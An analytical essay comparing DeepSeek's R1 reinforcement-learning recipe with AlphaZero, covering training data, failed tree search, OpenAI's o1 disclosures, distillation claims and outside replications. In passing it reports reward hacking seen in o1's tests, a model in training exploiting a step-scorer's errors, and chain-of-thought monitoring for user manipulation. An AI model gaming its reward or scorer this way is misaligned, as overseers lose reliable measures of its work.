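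R1-Zero seems to have reached this limit on easier material. Its accuracy on the three easiest levels of the MATH test reached 90 to 95% early in training and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek did not train on these problems, but R1-Zero's accuracy on easy training questions probably changed in a similar way.

GRPO resembles self-play in one way: it scores each answer against the model's other attempts, so the standard rises as the model improves. But the standard can't rise above a correct answer, so a model that gets every question in its set right needs someone to find harder ones, whereas a Go program that already beats every human can still learn from losing to itself.

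It's unclear how many questions DeepSeek used. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the 10,400 steps amount to 1.6 passes through the training data. At 32 questions a step, that is 332,800 questions counting repeats, or about 208,000 different ones. But the paper's list of training data contains only about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The text mentions another 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which would bring the total to only about 88,000.

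Adding the list's 66,000 general prompts still brings the total to only about 146,000, and DeepSeek used those prompts later, to train R1 to be helpful, with no fixed check. The list may describe a different version of the dataset from the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Anyone trying to repeat the run would have to guess which of the two figures to use, and one is about 2.6 times the other.

Even 208,000 questions is far fewer than 21 million games of Go, though questions and games aren't really comparable units. People wrote most of the questions, but the logic set includes synthetic puzzles, such as ciphers and arithmetic games. A program could generate these without limit, much as AlphaZero generates games. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have tried to build the whole method on such puzzles, and solving ciphers may not teach a model much about geometry.

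R1-Zero's attempts can be far longer than a game of Go. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per answer at first and 65,536 later, compared with 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath*. The model's average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. Longer reasoning evidently produced more right answers, so the training reinforced it. The drawback is that all those tokens are judged by a single result. AlphaZero also gets only one result per game, but its search provides a separate training target for every move.

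The rules of Go also have more uses in training than R1-Zero's checker. Silver and colleagues use them to exclude illegal moves, work out the position after each move in the search, recognise the end of a game and score it. Every line of play the search examines is therefore legal. R1-Zero's checker does not check the steps leading to an answer.

The science questions are all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a model can be rewarded for guessing. If it guesses among four options, it will get about 4 of 16 answers right, and GRPO will give each lucky guess +1.73, as in the worked example. Training would then teach the model to pick that option for that question instead of reasoning about it. Luck also affects single games of Go, but a bad move that happened to win will usually fare badly in the search the next time a similar position comes up. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs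 out of its data because it's hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

R1-Zero's training loop is more general than AlphaZero's in one respect. AlphaZero's single design could learn three different games, which Plaat calls surprising, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. DeepSeek trained one model on mathematics, programming, science and logic together, changing only the checker for each kind of question.

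### DeepSeek's attempts at tree search

DeepSeek tried to make its method much more like AlphaZero's. It reported the attempt as unsuccessful in the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* and again in the supplement to the later version.

DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its reasoning into steps, because single tokens are too small to be useful as units of search. A Monte Carlo tree search then explored alternative steps, guided by a value model trained beforehand to judge unfinished answers. DeepSeek trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, then repeated the process with the improved models. This is close to AlphaZero's loop, with reasoning steps in place of moves.

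DeepSeek gives two reasons why tree search didn't work at scale. First, language has exponentially more possible continuations than a board game. To keep the search manageable, the team limited how far it could extend each point in the tree, but then the search could get stuck on a line of reasoning that looked good locally. Second, DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge reasoning in fine detail. The value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes directly make the answers worse. Without a value model that got better each round, repeating the loop couldn't keep improving the results.

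The problem with the value model seems more basic than the size of the search space. Go also has far too many possible games for any computer to search in full. AlphaZero's search doesn't need to play every line to the end because its network can estimate fairly well who will win an unfinished game. If a value model could evaluate unfinished reasoning well enough, the size of the search space would matter much less.

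Half-finished reasoning is harder to judge than a half-finished game of Go. Stones stay on the board unless the opponent captures them, and the position contains nearly everything that matters for the result. A chain of thought can contain a mistake that the model corrects a thousand tokens later. In comparing GRPO with PPO, *DeepSeek-R1* says that as answers get longer, the model revises its earlier text more often and a partial answer reveals less about the final reward.

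An experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with both algorithms. In PPO, a number called λ controls how much training relies on the value model's predictions for unfinished answers. At the usual setting of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. When DeepSeek raised λ to 1, so that training relied on the actual final reward and used the value model only as a baseline, PPO came close to GRPO.

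DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the result. This failed because it was hard to define a step and to tell whether one was right, and because the model in training learned to exploit the scorer's errors. The scorer was still useful for choosing the best of several finished answers or guiding a search, but DeepSeek judged that the gains didn't justify the extra computing during training.

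These failures are limited evidence against tree search. DeepSeek published no scores for the attempts and didn't say which model it used. It places them early in the project, when it was also experimenting with small models. Even plain reinforcement learning brought those models no meaningful improvement on AIME, so if DeepSeek ran tree search on them, the models may explain the failure. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show these approaches can't work, and says tree search can still improve answers after training if a good value model is available. But it couldn't get the model to keep improving through its own search, which is what made AlphaZero work.

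Some of the search may have moved into the chain of thought. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in R1-Zero's answers and found five to seven times as many late in training as at the start. A model that tries an approach, identifies a problem and goes back is doing something like a search, though in a single line of text and with no separate record of which branches it has tried. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so the count alone doesn't prove that the model was searching better.

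Leaving out the search saves a good deal of work for anyone reproducing the method. Rebuilding AlphaZero requires a fast tree search, which has to run 160,000 simulations for a 200-move game at 800 simulations a move. For R1-Zero, ordinary text-generation software is enough, along with a checker and the GRPO update. Running this on a model the size of R1-Zero is still demanding. DeepSeek built a system with separate parts for writing answers, running the neural networks that assess them, checking them by rule and updating the model, and it had to run the slow rule-based checks alongside other work to avoid wasting time. The algorithm is simpler than AlphaZero's, but it requires a capable base model and a large stock of questions with trustworthy answers, neither of which AlphaZero needed.

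## What did DeepSeek and Qwen have to go on after o1?

DeepSeek and Qwen knew from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning could make a language model much better at reasoning, but they had to work out how to do it. They could draw on much published research, some of it DeepSeek's own. OpenAI researchers reportedly thought DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on text from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denies. DeepSeek probably reinvented the method knowing it could work, though outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI's outputs helped.

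### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

The most useful part of OpenAI's September 2024 post for a rival was probably a pair of plots. They showed o1's accuracy on AIME rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model worked on each problem. Both plots used a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplied the compute by the same factor. A rival could infer that modest early gains justified a much bigger run. OpenAI also called the training "highly data-efficient", which suggested that a follower might not need a huge number of problems.

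OpenAI's post described what o1 had learned to do, such as correcting its own mistakes, splitting a hard step into easier ones and dropping an approach that wasn't working. It included o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems, so outsiders could see what this kind of reasoning looked like. But OpenAI did not name its algorithm, explain how it calculated the reward, describe the training problems, or give the size of the model or the amount of computing.

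OpenAI also published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, and referred readers to it for details. OpenAI had seen some reward hacking in the tests, where a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The system card doesn't seem to have given rivals much more to work with. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, cites the post and the system card together for a single finding, that o1 improves with more computing power in training and in use.

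People who used o1 couldn't fill the gaps by studying its reasoning. ChatGPT users saw only a model-written summary of it. Developers paid for the hidden reasoning tokens without seeing them, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called frustrating. Researchers could still count the tokens, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) used the counts to study how much reasoning o1 did on different tasks.

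OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its thoughts unaltered. It also did not want to show users text that it had not trained to follow its policies. Whatever the main motive, rivals could not simply collect o1's reasoning and train a model on it.

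Three people who had worked on o1 discussed it in a talk that OpenAI posted in October 2024. According to the published summary, they talked about reinforcement learning, breaking problems into smaller steps and correcting errors, all of which OpenAI had already covered in its September post.

### What outsiders made of it

OpenAI's account of how o1 earned some of its test scores could easily have misled a reasonable reader into suspecting that scoring functions and search were central to its training too. o1's best AIME score depended on a learned scoring function, and OpenAI used a similar one for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 with extra programming training wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the function helped choose which 50 to submit. The model scored 213 points, compared with 156 when the submissions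 were chosen at random.

Public attempts to reproduce o1 that autumn took several approaches. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) analysed OpenAI's sample chains of thought and tried to build similar ones. It arranged reasoning steps in a tree, turned the tree into one long solution that included dead ends and corrections, and trained a model on the results. To judge individual steps, it considered MathShepherd, an open scoring model, or OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1.

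*OpenR* (2024) combined reinforcement learning with feedback on each reasoning step. *Scaling of Search and Learning* recommended search because it should produce better solutions to train on than simple sampling. *o1-Coder* (2024) reported that many people believed OpenAI had combined reinforcement learning with pre-training. It also used reinforcement learning, because people rarely write down how they think and worked examples of reasoning are expensive to make.

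DeepSeek tried both tree search and step-by-step rewards and gave them up. It could have avoided some of that work if OpenAI had disclosed whether o1 needed either one. Someone rebuilding AlphaGo Zero could find out from DeepMind's paper which methods it needed.

Lambert argued in Interconnects that a new training recipe rarely protects a company for long, because a proof of concept motivates others or the details leak. With o1, it is hard to separate the effects of motivation and leaks. Lambert mentions rumours that OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. If DeepSeek heard those rumours, it had more to go on than OpenAI's post.

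Knowing that a method works is most valuable when early results are bad, as DeepSeek's were. It first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. The method began to work when the company moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters. A team that had never heard of o1 might well have given up after the small models. But DeepSeek doesn't date these experiments, so it may have persisted for its own reasons before OpenAI announced o1.

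### What was already in the literature

The idea of training a model on reasoning that leads to right answers is at least two years older than o1. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning for many problems. A program keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. STaR already used checkable answers in place of human-written reasoning. Unlike GRPO, it trains the model only on successes and does not push it away from failures. In his lecture, Lambert lists STaR among several earlier works and says the key ideas weren't new, but o1 and R1 made them mainstream and effective.

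DeepSeek already had the GRPO algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the outcome makes long chains of thought emerge. Only the algorithm clearly predates o1, because the paper's list of contributions doesn't date the other two.

DeepSeek also lists *DeepSeekMath* among earlier studies that reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers. So *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, contained the algorithm but not R1-Zero's simpler recipe. DeepSeek still had a considerable advantage over a team starting from OpenAI's post, since it had its own algorithm and people who had used it on mathematics.

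In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in its Tülu 3 paper. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview the same month, so it is very unlikely to have got the idea from that paper. Tülu 3 is evidence that another group was using the same kind of reward at about the same time, though on a much smaller scale. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, wrote in Interconnects that its training runs normally lasted hundreds of steps, and only about 50 for the largest model, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The number of answers per step can differ between projects, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

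In Lambert's view, R1's first two training stages were scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed extensively. But the literature didn't show how much a long run would achieve. OpenAI's plots helped here by giving followers a reason to put far more computing into a method that had so far brought smaller gains.

Qwen had already used reinforcement learning to train an earlier mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on 66,000 questions with 32 sampled answers each, according to a comparison by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025). It had also used 2.5 million worked examples and a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters. R1-Zero-style training needs neither the worked examples nor the reward model, so Qwen's training setup was already more elaborate than the method required.

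It's less clear how Qwen made QwQ-32B-Preview. One of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that Qwen would not have needed anything from OpenAI beyond the idea. DeepSeek applied R1-Zero-style training to a Qwen base model of the same size, and the result scored 47% on AIME 2024, against 50% for QwQ-32B-Preview. The two models were also within two points of each other on MATH, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning alone could therefore explain QwQ-32B-Preview, but the experiment doesn't show that Qwen trained it that way.

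The best evidence that outsiders could find the training method without DeepSeek comes from SimpleRL, a project by Zeng, Huang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They published their work on 25 January 2025, five days after R1, but say they had finished many of the experiments before R1 came out and had "independently converged" on a similar approach. They used PPO where DeepSeek used GRPO, and rewarded a small model for correct answers to about 8,000 mathematics problems.

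Outsiders cannot easily verify that timing, and the group also presents the work as a replication of R1. Still, it would be hard to design, run and write up so many experiments in five days. The group claims independence from R1, not from o1. Zeng and colleagues describe the wider effort as a search for ways to build models like OpenAI's, so they too were working towards a goal OpenAI had set.

### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

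Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would have been a form of distillation, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). The article doesn't describe any evidence for this.

When *Nature* reviewed its paper that September, DeepSeek denied to the referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the base model's training data included AI-generated text already on the web.

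In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It accepts that the model may have gained knowledge indirectly because some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, but says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pre-training. It adds that the pre-training text contained a lot of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

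Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he couldn't be 100% sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University whom *Scientific American* does not identify as a reviewer, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

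Tunstall's argument is sensible, but DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's outputs without needing them. The training data would be better evidence, but DeepSeek did not publish it with the paper. In the revised paper, DeepSeek promises to release the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but gives the web address as "xxx". DeepSeek says it uploaded this data for the review, so the referees may have been able to examine more than the public can. Even the uploaded data would not include the pre-training text, which DeepSeek admits contained OpenAI answers.

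R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples, solved 77.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, nearly as many as R1. If DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero is accurate, any OpenAI text used in the later stages of training can account for very little of R1's strength in contest mathematics.

The later stages made a bigger difference to programming. R1-Zero had a Codeforces rating of 1,444 and R1 had 2,029, though almost half of that rise came in the final round of reinforcement learning. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8% when DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Most of the reasoning examples came from an earlier version of R1. The 200,000 or so non-reasoning examples included data DeepSeek had reused from V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't fully explain where that data came from. If OpenAI's outputs helped R1 directly, they more likely helped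 with code editing than with mathematics, and R1 still trailed o1 in code editing.

It's also unclear what DeepSeek could have copied to get such a high mathematics score. The most valuable text would have been o1's raw chains of thought, which OpenAI hid. Anyone with access to o1 could have used its final answers as an answer key or as examples of tidy solutions, but those answers would not have shown a model how to explore a problem at length. GPT-4o's working was visible, but by OpenAI's measurement it solved only 12% of the AIME problems. Imitating GPT-4o might have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but it couldn't by itself have produced a model that solved nearly 80%.

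Text from OpenAI's models on the web is harder to rule out as an influence, so DeepSeek ran an experiment with an older base model, Qwen2-Math-7B. Qwen released it in August 2024, before o1, so its training data can't have included o1's output. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

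So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that was never trained on o1's output. The experiment is less informative about R1, because the model's 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and a model from August 2024 could still have been trained on many answers from GPT-4 and other earlier OpenAI models. A proper test would be to train DeepSeek-V3-Base again with all such text removed. Outsiders would need DeepSeek's pre-training data and several million dollars to do it.

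After DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, in May 2025, TheZvi wrote in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that the company's claim not to have used distillation now seemed questionable. Doubts about the update are a reason to trust DeepSeek's word somewhat less, but they are not direct evidence about how it trained the January model.

### Copy or parallel discovery?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and the SimpleRL group seem to have discovered the same method in parallel. Their January releases all used simple reinforcement learning on final answers, without tree search, even though several public guides to reproducing o1 recommended more complicated methods. Because the groups reached it within weeks of each other, the method was probably not very hard to find once good base models existed. But rumours about o1 may have helped them all, in which case they were less independent than they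 look.

But none of them had published a comparable model before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek had been working on the techniques for months and might eventually have reached R1 without OpenAI. It's much less likely to have done so by January 2025, because the announcement gave it a reason to use its largest model and a long training run for the idea. DeepSeek therefore seems to have copied o1's goal and rediscovered most of its method, assuming the two methods were similar, which OpenAI has not published enough to confirm.

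The comparison with Go depends on how much R1 owed to OpenAI's outputs and how much to the checkable reward. If the outputs were essential, the 130-day lag mainly measures how fast a company can train on a leader's product, and the checkable reward deserves much less credit. In that case, a leader that guarded its outputs better could expect to stay ahead for longer. Go had a milder case of training on another program's outputs when Leela Zero used games from ELF OpenGo, though ELF's developers had released their program for anyone to use.

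If R1 was mostly a parallel discovery, the closest case in Go would be Tencent's Fine Art, which was strong before AlphaGo Zero. The short lag between o1 and R1 would then be poor evidence that the method is easy to copy, since DeepSeek would already have been working on it when o1 came out.

The evidence best fits an intermediate account, in which DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that the method worked and supplied the rest from its own research and the open literature. On that reading, the recipe was easy to guess because there are only so many ways to reward a correct answer, and the simplest one worked. This supports the hypothesis, since DeepSeek took no longer to match o1 without a recipe than Facebook took to build a superhuman Go program with one. But DeepSeek was also much better prepared than someone reading DeepMind's paper for the first time, so the two times aren't quite comparable.

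The later spread of reasoning models is closer to the Go case. Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the 2025 research on reinforcement learning for language models. After R1's release on 20 January 2025, a newcomer had a published method to follow, much as Pascutto did in October 2017.

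## What did others get when they repeated DeepSeek's method?

Other groups quickly copied much of R1's mathematical ability by training on its outputs. Within about two months, two groups had also matched DeepSeek's results from reinforcement learning alone on a mid-sized model. R1's own scores were harder to reach. The main projects that published their code and data either stayed about 30 points below R1 on AIME 2024 or relied on solutions written by R1 or another reasoning model.

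### What DeepSeek released and withheld

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1 for anyone to download, along with code for running them. It described the GRPO algorithm, the prompt template and the rule-based rewards in its paper. It did not release its training code, its reinforcement learning questions, or the roughly 800,000 worked examples it used to train the distilled models.

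DeepSeek also did not release the training configurations for either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the replications by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025). Researchers rebuilding R1-Zero that spring had to guess the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the length limit, and each wrong guess could waste a long training run.

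DeepSeek supplied many of these numbers in the revised paper that September. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added technical details, including the kinds of data it had trained on, in response to the referees' comments. The best-known replications were finished by then.

### Replications on small models

TinyZero is the smallest of the well-known replications. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released it within days of R1. They trained a base model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model learned to try combinations, check them and try again. The group put the cost at under $30.

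Countdown is closer to Go than contest mathematics is, because a program can generate unlimited new puzzles and check any answer. TinyZero is good evidence that the training loop is simple to build. It doesn't show much about how close replications come to R1's performance, because there is no reason to expect a model trained only on Countdown to do well on AIME.

SimpleRL, the Hong Kong project that was partly finished before R1 came out, did attempt contest mathematics. Zeng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model that Qwen had specialised in mathematics. They trained it on 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers to each. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, or from 5 problems to 10, and its average over five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. The AIME scores appear to come from a single attempt at each problem,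 so luck could account for a problem or two.

That left the model 46 points behind R1. But two other projects with the same base model, rStar-Math and PRIME, each scored 26.7% on AIME while using, according to Zeng and colleagues, more than 50 times as much data and more complicated methods.

Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on the worked solutions to the same 8,000 problems. Its AIME score fell to 3.3%, or one problem solved. The problems were therefore more useful for their checkable answers than as examples to imitate. A likely reason, given in *DeepSeek-R1*, is that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn.

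SimpleRL's results look inconsistent with DeepSeek's experience, since DeepSeek's own models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had not improved on AIME. The choice of base model probably explains much of the difference. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a follow-up that tried the method on a range of open base models, found that the models behaved differently from one another in training, and that training fails if the problems' difficulty doesn't suit the base model.

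### Matching DeepSeek at 32 billion parameters

The fairest test of whether outsiders could reproduce DeepSeek's method is to train a model that DeepSeek also trained. DeepSeek applied R1-Zero-style training to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Two teams tried to match this score in March 2025.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reported a score of 48.1% on AIME. Its lead over DeepSeek's run amounts to a third of one problem, so "equal" describes the result better than the team's word, "superior". It also led by about half a point on MATH and on GPQA Diamond. The team published its code, data, settings and weights.

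Their recipe was simpler than DeepSeek's in most respects. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They gave no extra reward for formatting, because the base model soon learned the format anyway. They also left out the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. They used PPO instead of GRPO and, like DeepSeek, found that PPO worked best with λ set to 1.

Preparing the data took more work. The team collected about 129,000 problems, mostly from public sources, and removed proofs and multiple-choice questions because a simple checker can't grade them reliably. They had a language model attempt the problems and dropped those it solved too easily or never solved. After 1,100 training steps, they selected about 13,000 problems that the model they were training still solved fewer than 4 times in 64, and trained on those for another 100 steps. In smaller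 experiments, training on the MATH problems alone soon stopped helping, which suggests that SimpleRL's 8,000 problems would not have improved a larger model much.

Open-Reasoner-Zero seems to have needed nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek's run to reach the same score. Hu and colleagues correctly say that their run needed only a tenth as many training steps, but the comparison is misleading because their steps were much larger. Each used 128 questions with 64 answers each, or 8,192 answers, whereas each of DeepSeek's used 512. Their model wrote about 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps, while DeepSeek's wrote a little more than 5 million over just over 10,000 steps. The amount of computing also depends on how long the answers were.

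The second team came from ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Its paper, *DAPO*, is dated 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1's release. Its model scored 50% on AIME 2024 after training on 17,000 problems. The team also published its code and data.

Its first attempt is more revealing than its final score. The team began with plain GRPO and got only 30%. Other groups were having similar trouble, and the team suggested that R1's paper might have left out critical details. It then added five changes one after another:

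| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The first change removes a source of false feedback. If the model runs out of space halfway through a sound solution, the checker finds no answer and marks it wrong, so training discourages good reasoning because it is long. The third change replaces this sudden failure with a penalty that grows with length, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching its maximum of −1 at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

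Second, the team raised GRPO's upper limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one round, from the usual 20% to 28%, to keep the model's answers more varied. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because 20% more would take it past 1. Common choices therefore soon dominate, and the model's answers to a question become nearly identical.

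The fourth change corrects an imbalance between short and long answers. Plain GRPO averages over each answer before combining them, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, it penalizes long, repetitive answers too little, and the model learns too little from good long ones.

The last change added the most, eight points. The team kept sampling until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers, because questions without a mix gave no training signal. The changes were added in a fixed order, so this one might have added less if it had come first. The smaller gains in the table, of one or two points, amount to less than one AIME problem and could be noise.

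DeepSeek's revised paper suggests that the ByteDance team was right about missing details. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the limit on probability changes to 10 instead of 0.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 could in principle rise to 0.11. The paper adds that a lower limit can make the model worse, and credits one of DeepSeek's researchers with proposing a large one. The ByteDance team had found a mild version of the same fix six months before DeepSeek published its setting. This setting probably doesn't explain the whole 17-point shortfall, since the ByteDance team's version added only two points.

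The two successful recipes differ in algorithm, data and most of the details, yet their scores were within two points of each other and within three of DeepSeek's. The method therefore seems to tolerate such differences once the obvious faults are fixed. Outsiders found those faults within two months, even without DeepSeek's settings.

### How much easier it was to copy R1's outputs

DeepSeek compared three models with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, and the distilled model scored highest. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning, and it scored 72.6%. The same base model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone, a difference of nearly eight problems out of 30. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0%.

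The distilled model also did better outside contest mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, it scored 57.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the scores were 62.1% and 55.0%.

Distillation also worked on much smaller models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL's base model, scored 55.5% after DeepSeek trained it on the same examples, compared with 33.3% for SimpleRL. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model built on Llama, Meta's open model family, scored 50.4%, about the same as the ByteDance team's model, which had four times as many parameters.

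One reason for the difference is the amount of feedback. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and in fine-tuning the model learns to predict each token. Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model produced only about 5 million scores, one for each finished answer. A worked example also shows the model good reasoning that it might almost never find by chance.

Outsiders could collect such examples themselves because R1 was free to run and, unlike o1, showed its full chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues list several projects that did so. The sizes below are numbers of worked examples or, for reinforcement learning, numbers of problems.

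| Project | Starting model | Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | Points below R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 33.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run | Qwen2.5-32B | not stated | 47.0 | 32.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | 48.1 | 31.7 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50 | 29.8 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 examples | 57.1 | 22.7 |
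| DeepSeek's distilled model | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 7.2 |
| Light-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76,000 examples, then 3,600 | 73.0 | 6.8 |
| AM | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.4 million examples | 76.5 | 3.3 |

LIMO's result is the most surprising. With only 817 worked examples, chosen for quality from solutions by human experts and several models including R1, it did better than any of the reinforcement learning runs. The comparison isn't exact, because LIMO started from a model that Qwen had already trained to follow instructions. The examples probably taught the model to reason longer and more carefully with the mathematics it already knew, since a few hundred examples can't have taught it much new mathematics.

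These scores need some caution, because the test problems may have leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO, of the projects they discuss, described a proper check for this. Light-R1's developers reported that several public datasets contained problems from the MATH test. Many of the datasets also draw on the same collection of problems, so they are not fully independent. But Light-R1's developers did check their data, and their model still scored 73.0%, so leaked problems are unlikely to explain the general pattern.

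So R1's finished reasoning was the easiest part to copy. Its training recipe took more work, but outsiders had it running on a mid-sized model by March. They hadn't repeated R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% after the same kind of training on a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had also published the base model's weights, but outsiders lacked the computing power and software to train a model of that size.

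DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion. It called distillation economical and effective but warned that progress beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. Distillation also requires an existing strong model whose reasoning can be copied, and all the distilled models in the table score below R1.

### How far Open-R1 got

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild all of this in public, in three steps. The first was to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by collecting solutions from R1. The second was to reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would require new sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code. The third was to take a base model through the whole sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that had produced R1.

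Only the first step was complete by late May 2025, and it was the step that depended most on DeepSeek. For OpenR1-Math-220k, its main mathematics dataset, Hugging Face took 220,000 problems from a public collection and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. R1 also wrote all 350,000 solutions in the later collection, which covered more subjects.

Hugging Face itself mostly selected and checked solutions. A program called Math-Verify compared most of the final answers with the known ones, and a Llama model judged the remaining 12% or so. The company found that models trained on a subset of 94,000 problems did better than models trained on the full set, perhaps because the other problems were easier.

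Open-R1 had therefore replicated DeepSeek's distillation, but not R1 itself. Hu and colleagues and the ByteDance team did much of the plan's second step while Hugging Face was still on the first, though only for mathematics and some general reasoning problems, and on a smaller model than R1-Zero's. Open-R1 helped Hu and colleagues a little, since they used Math-Verify to grade their model and took some of their problems from Hugging Face's dataset.

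### Leela Zero's use of ELF games

In Go, the games that Leela Zero took from the stronger ELF networks were useful for much the same reason as R1's solutions. ELF had already found good moves by searching, so Leela Zero's network could learn them without discovering them first.

But the volunteers relied on ELF less than Open-R1 relied on R1. Leela Zero had been improving through its own self-play for about six months before ELF came out, and it kept producing its own games afterwards. ELF's games may have saved the volunteers months of computing, but they didn't cap Leela Zero's strength, since it eventually surpassed ELF.

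A distilled reasoning model could in principle overtake its teacher in the same way, if it were then trained with reinforcement learning on its own answers. DeepSeek left this step out to show what distillation could do alone, but said that reinforcement learning could improve the distilled models substantially.

The bigger difference is that some Go replications, including ELF and KataGo, learned from self-play without using another program's games. Copying therefore can't explain the strength of open Go programs, but it is harder to rule out as an explanation for the strength of reasoning models.

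### Has anyone reached R1's level independently?

None of the replications above reached R1's level without learning from another model's solutions. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO come closest to independence, because their models learned only from problems and final answers. They solved about nine fewer problems than R1 on AIME 2024. Even they may not be fully independent, because Qwen has not published the text it trained the base model on, and some of that text may have come from other models, as some of DeepSeek's did.

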